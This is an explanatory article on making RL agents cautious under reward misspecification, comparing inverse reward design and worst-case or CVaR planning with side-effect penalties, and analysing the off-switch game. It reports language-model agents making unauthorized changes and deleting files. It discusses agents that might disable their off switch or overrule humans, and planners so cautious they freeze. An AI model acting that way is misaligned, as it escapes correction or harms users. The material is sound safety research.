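# Caution from uncertainty about the reward compared with explicit side-effect penalties

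## Two ways to make an agent careful when its reward may be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and an agent (a program or robot that acts repeatedly in some environment) learns or computes the behaviour with the highest total. People write the reward function or train a model to supply it, and they leave things out. An agent that scores well on an incomplete function can do unintended damage, even if its learning works perfectly.

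*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls this the problem of negative side effects. Its example is a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water on the way. If the objective covers only one aspect of a large environment, the agent is in effect indifferent to everything else, so it will accept a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets or walls, and no designer will list everything.

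*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to get from A to B with a vase on the shortest path. In a simple version with numbers, a robot earns 10 for reaching a door. The short route breaks a vase, which the reward does not account for, while a detour spares the vase but reduces the reward by 2. By the written reward, the short route is worth 10, the detour 8 and staying put 0, so the robot breaks the vase. Let $c$ be the designer's loss if the vase breaks. The short route is really worth $10 - c$, so the detour is better whenever $c$ is more than 2. Taking the detour wastes 2 if the vase is worthless, but breaking a valuable vase loses $c - 2$ compared with the detour, which could be a great deal.

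Software agents built on language models now make mistakes of this kind in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The agent made a change the user had not authorized in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on a linked internal ticket. Ambiguous requests account for much of the total, because on those tasks the benchmark counts any change made before a clarifying question as a violation. On unambiguous tasks, the agent overstepped in 4.1% of successful runs. These unauthorized changes may or may not have hurt anyone. The user reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) do concern harm, although they can't show how often it occurs. Of these reports, 39% involve deletion and 42% involve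 damage outside the project the agent was working on. One agent trying to fix a missing header removed the entire toolchain.

### The basic terms

The usual model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In the vase example, a state records where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. If the state left out the vase, neither a reward nor a penalty computed from states could depend on whether it broke. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes a practical form of this problem, in which existing measures of impact need observable states but advanced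 agents work in open-ended environments that nobody can observe in full.

A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each one. The discount factor, $\gamma$, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. A reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 9 if $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 3.5 if $\gamma = 0.9$. The vase example uses $\gamma = 1$ because the charge of 2 already accounts for the longer walk.

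The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. $V_R(s)$ is the highest value any policy can get from $s$ under reward $R$. The Q-value of an action $a$ in $s$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards.

$$Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_R(s')$$

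Suppose the robot's first step commits it to a route. Under the written reward, the first step has a Q-value of 10 on the short route and 8 on the detour. Standing still for one step, the no-op action $\varnothing$, also has a Q-value of 10, because the robot can take the short route next. Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. It matters because many penalties compare what the agent does with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

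The proxy reward is the function the designer wrote. The true reward captures what the designer wants, including what was never written down. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) points out that outside a test environment, neither the designer nor the agent has access to the true reward. A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task does not require and that lowers the value attainable under the true reward. The condition about attainable value follows *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022). The condition about the task excludes intended changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, but not avoidable ones, such as breaking a vase on the way to a door.

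A prior is a probability distribution over possibilities before seeing some evidence, and a posterior is the distribution after updating on that evidence with Bayes' theorem. Suppose the robot's prior gives equal probability to two reward functions, one with $c = 0$ and one with $c = 20$. These two make up its hypothesis space, the set of reward functions to which it gives any probability. Its evidence is a written reward that omits vases. If the designer wrote and tested that reward in a room without vases, the omission was equally likely under both reward functions, so the posterior stays at one half each. Now suppose a vase stood on the short route during testing, and a designer who cared about it would have noticed the breakage and corrected the reward nine times out of ten. Then the omission has probability 1 under $c = 0$ and 0.1 under $c = 20$, and the posterior probability of $c =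 20$ drops to 1 in 11.

### The two remedies

One remedy makes the agent uncertain about the true reward. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent treats the proxy as evidence and forms a posterior over possible true rewards. It then plans cautiously for the worst case, scoring each plan by its lowest value across the plausible rewards and choosing the plan with the highest score. If $c$ could be 0 or 20, the lowest score is −10 for the short route and 8 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. It spares the vase because one of the rewards it cannot rule out penalizes breaking it, not because it has a general notion of damage.

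An agent's caution depends on its planning rule as well as its posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a small grid where the learner knows the reward of every tile except one, which lies on the quicker route to the goal. The learner sees a single demonstration that fits either route. When it plans with the average reward under its posterior, it crosses the unknown tile, because crossing has a Q-value of 8.0 and going around has a Q-value of 5.2. When it plans with the average minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and it goes around.

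The other remedy keeps the written reward and subtracts a penalty for changing the world or for changing what the agent could still do. The penalty has a measure of change, a baseline for comparison (such as doing nothing) and a weight. Once the vase is broken, the robot can never get back to a state with a whole vase, so a penalty for lost options is large on the short route and small on the detour. If the two penalties differ by more than 2, the robot goes around, whether or not anybody values the vase. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) explain in *Conservative Agency* why this might work: a broken vase hinders every objective that involves vases, and an agent that preserves its options for many arbitrary objectives will often preserve them for the correct one too.

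To protect the vase, either remedy must subtract more than 2 from the short route's score. In worst-case planning, the amount subtracted depends on the hypothesis space. If that space held only rewards with $c$ between 0 and 1, the short route would score 9 at worst, and the robot would still break the vase. With a side-effect penalty, the amount depends on the measure and the weight. If the weight is too small, the robot breaks the vase, and if it is so large that even the detour's penalty exceeds 8, the robot stays where it is. Worst-case planning can also keep the robot from moving, if some plausible reward makes every route look terrible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit another drawback of worst-case planning, which is that a robot that avoids whatever it is unsure about will avoid an unexpected pot of gold along with the lava. In practice some of these inputs will be wrong, so the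 choice between the remedies depends largely on how bad the results are when that happens.

### Where the two ideas came from

Amodei and colleagues listed both remedies in 2016. Their "impact regularizer" would penalize change to the environment, but they warned that penalizing distance from the starting state would make the agent resist every change, including changes made by people. Their "reward uncertainty" approach would give the agent a prior that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. They expected both approaches to have trouble defining the baseline against which change is measured.

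"Inverse Reward Design" followed in 2017. In its example, a designer writes a reward for a world of grass and dirt paths, and the robot later meets lava. No training map contained lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, and that weight remains uncertain in the posterior. Later that year, Leike and colleagues discussed this approach together with side-effect penalties. They noted that choosing a risk-averse policy under reward uncertainty roughly corresponds to choosing a baseline for a side-effect penalty.

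In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability, a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would be in the baseline. In 2019, Turner and colleagues introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP). It replaces the reachability of states with the value the agent could obtain under a set of auxiliary rewards, extra reward functions used only to measure change. Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked on both reward uncertainty and side-effect penalties, as first author of the inverse reward design paper and a co-author of the AUP paper.

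Recent papers still use these designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing at that step and averages the losses over several Q-functions. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the AUP penalty to language-model agents, using scores from a group of overseers in place of the Q-functions. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) takes the uncertainty-based approach. It combines several reward estimates and gives extra weight to the lower ones to curb overestimation.

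### What kinds of evidence exist

In 2022 Turner and colleagues studied an agent that learns the true reward only at some later time. They proved that its best plan until then trades off average reward against the ability to pursue whichever reward turns out to be the true one. This links preserving options to uncertainty about the reward, but only if the agent's behaviour cannot affect when it learns the true reward. The AUP paper gives a narrower proof that the learning algorithm settles on stable Q-values, which leaves open whether the resulting behaviour is safe.

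Gridworlds are grids on which an agent moves one cell at a time, and those of Leike and colleagues are at most ten by ten. The experimenter can write down a true reward, hide it from the agent and score the agent by it, so harm is easy to measure. Leike and colleagues call such environments "minimal safety checks", meaning that an algorithm that fails on them will probably fail in complicated settings as well. Passing is much weaker evidence that an algorithm will succeed in those settings. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight weights for each penalty in each environment and kept the one with the best average performance. Their experiments can therefore show that a good weight exists, but not that a designer without the hidden score would find it.

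*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced SafeLife, a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The levels are random and offer many opportunities for side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) compares SafeLife with gridworlds and notes that the disorder in SafeLife unfolds over time. Agents receive separate scores for reward and side effects. SafeLife is too large for exact calculation, so it can test whether a penalty still works when the agent has to learn an approximation of it. The people who built the benchmark still chose what counts as a side effect.

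In misspecification studies, researchers deliberately give the learner a wrong assumption and measure the harm. Bajgar and colleagues ran a small study of this kind on a method that infers rewards from an expert's behaviour and must assume how reliably the expert picks the best action. They used experts at four levels of reliability and trained the learner under each of the four assumptions for every expert, with 30 random seeds. Slightly underestimating the expert's reliability did less harm than overestimating it. Such studies offer the most direct evidence on which remedy fails less badly, but they can only compare errors that the researchers thought to include.

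Language-model experiments test the same ideas on systems close to the ones people use, but their results are hard to score. Nobody can write down the true reward for an office assistant, so researchers use a stand-in, such as the list of authorized changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. A method can look careful by that measure and still break something that the people who wrote the list forgot.

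## Why averaging over possible rewards does not by itself produce caution

In the grid experiment by Bajgar and colleagues, the learner that planned with its average reward chose to cross the one tile it had no information about. Any agent that maximizes expected reward over a fixed posterior can do the same, because it behaves exactly like an agent that is certain of a single reward function, the posterior's average.

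### The equivalence with the mean reward

Suppose the posterior gives probability $p_i$ to the reward function $R_i$. An agent with policy $\pi$ passes through states $s_t$ and takes actions $a_t$. Its expected total reward, averaged over the posterior, is

$$\sum_i p_i\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i p_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

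where $\bar R = \sum_i p_i R_i$ is the mean reward. The first step is linearity of expectation: the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so the agent can average over rewards before or after it averages over what might happen. The two ends of the equation agree for every policy, so the policy that is best for one is best for the other.

The proof requires that the agent learn nothing about the true reward while acting. If it learned something and reacted to it, it would take different actions under different $R_i$, and a single expectation over states and actions would no longer cover every $R_i$.

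In the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this equivalence as their reason for not maximizing expected reward. Maximizing it would ignore the uncertainty that the rest of their method is designed to obtain.

In the vase example, suppose that breaking the vase has a 0.1 probability of causing a loss of 10 for the designer and otherwise causes no loss. The mean loss is 1, so the short route scores 10 − 1 = 9 and the detour scores 8. The robot therefore breaks the vase. It would do the same if it were certain that the loss was 1, or if it assigned a probability of 0.001 to a loss of 1,000.

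Averaging protects the vase when the mean loss is more than 2. If $c = 0$ and $c = 20$ are equally likely, the mean loss is 10 and the robot takes the detour. After a test in a room with a vase lowers the probability of $c = 20$ to 1 in 11, the mean loss is about 1.8 and the robot takes the short route. That is a reasonable gamble if the probabilities are right, but they depend on the assumption that a designer who cared about the vase would notice the breakage nine times out of ten. If such a designer would notice only half the time, the probability should be 1 in 3 and the mean loss 6.7, which is more than the 2 the robot saves by taking the short route.

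Planning with the mean reward can still work well. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write a separate reward for each training environment, inferred a posterior over the true reward from all of them and planned with its mean. In new environments, the shortfall from the best achievable reward was, on average, 69.8% smaller for these plans than for plans based on one reward written for all the environments together. Ratner and colleagues note that planning with the mean ignores uncertainty about the reward, so the improvement must have come from a better estimate, not from caution.

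### How later information changes the choice

One way to make the robot cautious is to replace the average with a risk-averse objective such as worst-case planning, which here scores the short route at 0 and the detour at 8.

The other way keeps the average but lets the robot learn more before it has to commit. Suppose the owner is equally likely to want the vase kept or broken, and breaking it lowers the reward by 10 in the first case and raises it by 10 in the second. These effects cancel out, so the short route averages 10 and the detour 8. If the owner never says anything, the robot breaks the vase.

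Now suppose the owner will say which it is once the robot has reached the door, and that the robot can then go back and break the vase without a further penalty. Breaking it now still scores 10, because the robot has no choice left to make once the vase is broken. The detour scores 8 plus an even chance of another 10, or 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 13. The robot takes the detour, although it is no more averse to risk than before. Keeping the vase whole adds 5 to the detour's score because the robot can act on the owner's answer.

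A late answer is worth less. If the robot discounts the extra 10 by $\gamma = 0.9$ for each step it waits, an answer that takes nine steps or more no longer justifies the detour. Turner and colleagues find the same limit in their general model. As the expected wait for the true reward goes to infinity, the agent can do no better than maximize the mean reward.

The robot may break the vase even if the owner would promptly say whether it matters. Under the first set of beliefs, breaking the vase loses 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. If the robot takes the detour, the owner's answer can't raise its score, because the robot would leave the vase alone if it matters and gain nothing by breaking it if it doesn't. The detour scores 8 either way, and the short route still scores 9 on average. So the robot breaks the vase, even though it is uncertain about the reward and expects to learn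 the truth.

The robot would behave better if it could ask before choosing a route. Nine times out of ten it would hear that the vase doesn't matter and score 10, and otherwise it would take the detour and score 8, which averages 9.8. Asking first raises its average score by 0.8. If interrupting the owner lowers its score by more than that, the robot breaks the vase without asking.

### The off-switch game

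The best-known argument that uncertainty makes machines safer uses information in this second way. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know how much the human would value a certain action. This unknown value is $U$, and switching the robot off has value 0. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch.

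A rational human presses the switch exactly when $U$ is negative, so waiting yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between that and the better of its other two options:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

This is never negative, because $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0 for every $U$. It is strictly positive if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. The robot then leaves its off switch working because it expects the human to press it only when switching the robot off is better.

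In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. An AI assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, and the value of the booking is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, the user approves 60% of the time, and approved bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

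Nothing in this game makes the robot averse to risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say in their introduction that an agent can replace a distribution over rewards with its mean if it cannot learn more about them, and that an off switch breaks this condition. For waiting to be the better option, the human's choice must also depend on $U$. If the switch went off at random, waiting would yield some fraction of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never better than the best of acting and switching off.

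The condition that $U$ could be negative matters in the vase example. With the first set of beliefs, the short route is worth either 10 or 0 compared with staying put, so it is never worse than staying put. A human who can only switch the robot off, and can't send it on the detour, would have no reason to do so, and the robot therefore gains nothing by waiting.

Real people also make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who is more likely to choose wrongly when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its incentive to wait becomes

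$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi_H'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the robot act, $\pi_H'$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's choices depend on $U$. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if it were overruled at random. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is sure of its task and has little to learn from the toddler pressing a red button.

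Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

### Whether an uncertain agent is automatically careful

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that "an appropriate level of uncertainty" about objectives leads to safer designs. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of this approach, in which Russell went further. He accepted that an agent with nothing more to learn could maximize mean utility, but said that in general an agent will act cautiously, ask permission and observe more.

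Some recent versions of the claim are narrower. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that learns a person's tastes from that person's imperfect choices. They find that uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone, which is weaker than saying it is sufficient. *The Veto Variable* (2026) limits the result to agents with well-founded uncertainty and a correct model of the humans they learn from.

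The result depends heavily on how the assistant models the human. Neth considers an assistant that is more confident about the hotel and puts its value anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If the user's answer is misleading with probability $\epsilon$, asking is worth only $40.5 - 41\epsilon$, so the assistant stops asking once $\epsilon$ passes about 1.2%. By the same arithmetic, the less confident assistant would keep asking until the error rate passed about 31%. Ignoring an unreliable answer can be the right decision if the assistant's prior is sensible. But Neth points out that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. This is a serious objection because an agent with a badly wrong prior could overrule the people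 who might correct it.

An agent may also skip asking when the human is perfectly rational but doesn't know everything the agent knows. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

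| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best reply is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average of 1. They do better, with an average of 1.75, if the assistant runs the old code without asking and waits only when it has the new code. Running the old code without asking is fairly harmless here, because the assistant still asks about the code that could crash the computer. But Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often.

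Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, show that the original result also depends on the game lasting one round and on feedback being no burden. In a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, a robot told to switch off after proposing the first may stay on to propose the second. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "switch off" removes that incentive. The burden of feedback is harder to deal with. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be useless, and one that asks less often will sometimes act on a guess. Freedman and Gleave add that their disobedient robots mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected.

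Yudkowsky objects that a robot could disable its off switch, learn all it can about what people want, and then act on the result. The off-switch paper also notes that a robot with other sources of information might have a reason to disable the switch. Yudkowsky argues that an agent stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can foresee this point and protect itself in advance. Russell replied that the robot would still ask unless it was sure that continuing to observe was harmless, and that a disastrous result requires a prior that rules out what people really want. They agree that an agent with nothing left to learn can maximize the mean of the rewards it still considers possible. They disagree about whether that mean will be close enough to human values, and Yudkowsky expects it to be far away under any learning rule that people now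 know how to write.

Adding risk aversion doesn't necessarily help, because it can make an agent less willing to learn. Neth notes that agents that give special weight to the worst outcomes sometimes avoid information, since evidence can be misleading. Suppose the robot with the first set of beliefs can ask about the vase before it sets out, but it must act on the answer and has a small chance of mishearing it. If it asks, the worst outcome is that it wrongly hears that the vase doesn't matter, breaks it, and scores 0. The detour scores 8 for certain. A robot that averages would ask, while a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour without asking. This keeps the vase safe, but the robot never learns whether the detour was necessary, and nine times out of ten it wasn't.

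## Inverse reward design and planning for the worst plausible reward

A robot needs a posterior over rewards to plan for the worst plausible one. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this posterior from the proxy reward the designer wrote. They assume that the designer chose the proxy with a particular training environment in mind and that it makes the robot behave well there. The proxy is then good evidence about what the designer wants in that environment but poor evidence about anything the environment lacks. They compare this to conversation, where a listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that some aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

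### From the proxy to a posterior

The method describes behaviour by counting features, such as squares of grass crossed. A trajectory $\xi$ is one complete run through an environment, and $\phi(\xi)$ is its list of feature counts. A reward function is a list of weights $w$, one per feature, and the reward for a trajectory is the sum of each count times its weight, $w^\top \phi(\xi)$. The true weights are $w^*$, the proxy's weights are $\tilde w$, and the training environment is $\tilde M$.

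The robot first works out how it would behave in training if it optimized the proxy. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature counts of that behaviour. The model then assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that work well:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)$$

The term $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ is the true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, so a proxy becomes more likely as that value rises. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability that the true weights are $w$:

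$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi_v\big)\, dv$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, $v$ runs over every proxy the designer could have written, and $\tilde\phi_v$ is the list of average feature counts that $v$ would produce in training.

The parameter $\beta$ represents the designer's competence. If $\beta = 0$, the designer picks a proxy at random and the robot learns nothing from it. As $\beta$ grows, the probability that the designer picks the best available proxy approaches 1.

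The vase example shows how much the robot's caution depends on $\beta$. Suppose $c = 0$ and $c = 20$ are equally likely, and the designer can write either a proxy that ignores vases or one that penalizes breaking them. The training room has a vase on the short route. The first proxy produces the short route, which is truly worth 10 if $c = 0$ and −10 if $c = 20$, and the second produces the detour, which is worth 8 either way. The designer writes the first proxy. The posterior probability of $c = 20$ is then 0.47 if $\beta = 0.01$, 0.21 if $\beta = 0.1$, and less than 1 in 50 million if $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 1$, a robot that planned for the worst of a thousand rewards drawn from its posterior would almost certainly never draw $c = 20$ and would break the vase, so overestimating the designer's reliability can remove the robot's caution.

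The normalizing constant $\tilde Z(w)$ makes the candidate rewards comparable. Without it, a candidate that added 100 to every trajectory would look $e^{100\beta}$ times more likely than an otherwise identical one, although both recommend the same behaviour. In most uses of Bayes' rule, the normalizing constant is the same for every candidate and cancels, but $\tilde Z(w)$ changes with $w$. Computing it exactly requires solving a planning problem for every proxy the designer could have written.

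Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies, and they found that it helped to include the candidate $w$ in the sample. The other compares the proxy's behaviour with all possible trajectories instead of with the results of all possible proxies:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp\big(w^\top \phi(\xi)\big)\, d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

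This gives the same posterior as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way to infer a reward from an expert's demonstrations. In effect, the robot optimizes the proxy reward in the training environment, treats the result as if an expert had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and infers the expert's reward.

### Why the weight on lava stays unknown

Because the training map has no lava, every training trajectory has a lava count of 0, whichever proxy produced it. The lava weight is multiplied by 0 in both the numerator of the posterior and the normalizing constant, so changing it from −100 to +100 does not affect the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior.

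This holds for every value of $\beta$. A proxy written for a world without lava gives no information about lava, even if the designer is perfect, just as a test in a room without vases gave no information about $c$.

A similar gap arises when two features always occur together in training. If two sensors both recognize the target correctly throughout training, the robot's behaviour there depends only on the sum of their weights. The posterior therefore doesn't determine which sensor to trust when they disagree, so a cautious robot heads for a target that both recognize.

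The robot's caution about lava thus comes entirely from its prior, which must give some probability to large negative weights on things the robot hasn't encountered. The robot also needs features that distinguish lava from dirt, since otherwise the true reward may lie outside its hypothesis space.

### Rules for planning under the posterior

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weights from the posterior and plan for the worst of them, which they do in two ways. The first finds the lowest total for the whole trajectory, and the second finds the lowest reward separately at each step:

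$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\, \min_w\, w^\top\phi(\xi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \min_w\, w^\top\phi(s_t)$$

The second rule is more pessimistic because it can use a different reward at every step. Suppose one plausible reward subtracts 5 for breaking a vase and nothing for scratching the floor, and another does the reverse. A route that does both would otherwise earn 10, and a harmless route earns 3. If the robot uses the worst reward for the whole trajectory, the damaging route loses 5 under either reward and scores 5, so the robot takes it. If it uses the worst reward at each step, the damaging route loses 5 twice and scores 0, so the robot takes the harmless route. It is then guarding against a reward that penalizes both kinds of damage, which isn't in its posterior.

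In a preliminary comparison, the more pessimistic step-by-step rule was considerably more robust, probably because the robot works with a limited sample. The whole-trajectory rule guards against every hazard only if a single draw gives all of them low reward, whereas the step-by-step rule needs only one low reward per hazard, and these can come from different draws. Both rules are sensitive to where the features' zero point is set. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a more general version of the step-by-step idea, applying a risk measure over the posterior each time a state's value is calculated.

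When breaking the vase has a 0.1 probability of losing 10, worst-case planning favours the detour by 8 to 0. It would do so even at a probability of 0.001, as long as the set of rewards the robot considered included the one that penalises breaking the vase. That set is a random sample, so the number of draws implicitly affects how cautious the robot is. At a probability of 0.001, ten draws have a 1% chance of including the penalising reward, and a thousand draws have a 63% chance.

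Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, make that setting explicit. They use conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. If $X$ is the value of a plan under a reward drawn from the posterior, and $1-\alpha$ is the fraction of outcomes to consider, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_\sigma \Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\sigma - X,\, 0)\big]\Big)$$

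For a continuous distribution, this equals the average of $X$ below its $(1-\alpha)$ quantile. With $\alpha = 0.9$, for example, it is the average of the worst tenth. The table gives the short route's score under several rules. The detour always scores 8.

| Rule | Probability 0.1 of losing 10 | Probability 0.001 of losing 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 9 | 9.99 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0 | 9.9 |
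| CVaR, worst 20% | 5 | 9.95 |

Unlike the worst case, CVaR depends on the probabilities. A planner that uses CVaR protects the vase when the risk of a loss of 10 is one in ten, but accepts that risk when it is one in a thousand.

Brown and colleagues also let the user combine the two aims by maximizing $\lambda$ times the average plus $(1-\lambda)$ times the CVaR. In the first column, with CVaR taken over the worst 10%, the short route scores $9\lambda$, so the robot breaks the vase only if $\lambda$ is above 8/9. Their method accepts any posterior, including one from inverse reward design, and finds the best policy by linear programming. In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace machine parts, where neglecting an old machine had a low expected cost but a small chance of a very high one. The policy that maximized the average never replaced anything, while the one that maximized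 CVaR sometimes replaced parts in the middle stages of ageing and always replaced them in the last stage.

### Avoiding good novelties

The main objection to this approach is that it also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a pot of gold. If neither lava nor gold appeared in training, the posterior for both weights is the prior, and a robot with the same prior for both treats them alike. In a world full of unfamiliar things, every useful plan may pass near something that is terrible under some plausible reward.

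Brown and colleagues argue that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A self-driving car that detects a strange object in the road should slow down or change lanes. A robot vacuum that encounters a new floor pattern risks much less harm, and avoiding the pattern in case it is lava would be excessive. They add that even a car can be too cautious, for example if it never merges onto a busy highway.

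Penalizing variance, another common form of caution, can be worse still. A tile that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 can't hurt the robot, since its worst case is 0. But its average is 50 and its variance is 2,500, so a robot that subtracts the variance from the average scores it at −2,450. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tested both kinds of rule on a grid. In the example runs, a robot that planned for the worst of 100 sampled rewards stayed close to its starting point, and so did one that subtracted 100 times the variance. Liampas warns that a large enough variance penalty could make an agent choose a harmful action because the agent was certain of its reward.

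But risk aversion does not always steer an agent away from the unfamiliar. In a grid with red and white cells, Brown and colleagues gave their agent one demonstration, which suggested that red was worse than white but not how much worse. When the agent optimized only for the worst 5% of outcomes, it still took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells probably carried a penalty too and the longer route crossed more of them. When they scored the agent by how much better it did than the demonstrator, it avoided red. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the advantage of scoring relative to the demonstrator: the agent imitates the demonstrator where it is unsure and tries to do better where it is confident.

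Bajgar and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by planning cautiously, using 100 random eight-by-eight grids with five short demonstrations for each. They planned once for the average reward and once for the worst 10%, then scored the results by the true reward on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and the best possible gets 100.

| Source of the posterior | Planning for the average | Planning for the worst 10% |
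|---|---|---|
| Slow sampling method, used as the reference | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Bajgar and colleagues' faster approximation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Older approximation, badly overconfident | −22.2 | 36.7 |

Caution made little difference to the true reward earned when the posterior was good. It helped more with the overconfident posterior, whose 90% intervals contained the true reward for only 52% of states, raising performance from worse than random to mediocre. This suggests that risk aversion can compensate for some errors in the posterior, although these grids contained nothing comparable to lava.

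The same experiment shows why a cautious agent misses good options. The best policy under the true reward averaged −4.1 over the worst 10% of rewards in the reference posterior, compared with 62.1 for the cautious policy. The demonstrations covered at most 25 states, and the best policy did not avoid the others. An agent that knows only the demonstrations cannot tell that entering those states is safe.

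### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer questions would be key to solving the problem. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed this idea in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. Their agent shows the designer a small set of reward functions, the designer picks the one that produces the best behaviour in the training environment, and the agent updates its posterior as in inverse reward design. Because each question has only a few options, the normalizing constant becomes a short sum.

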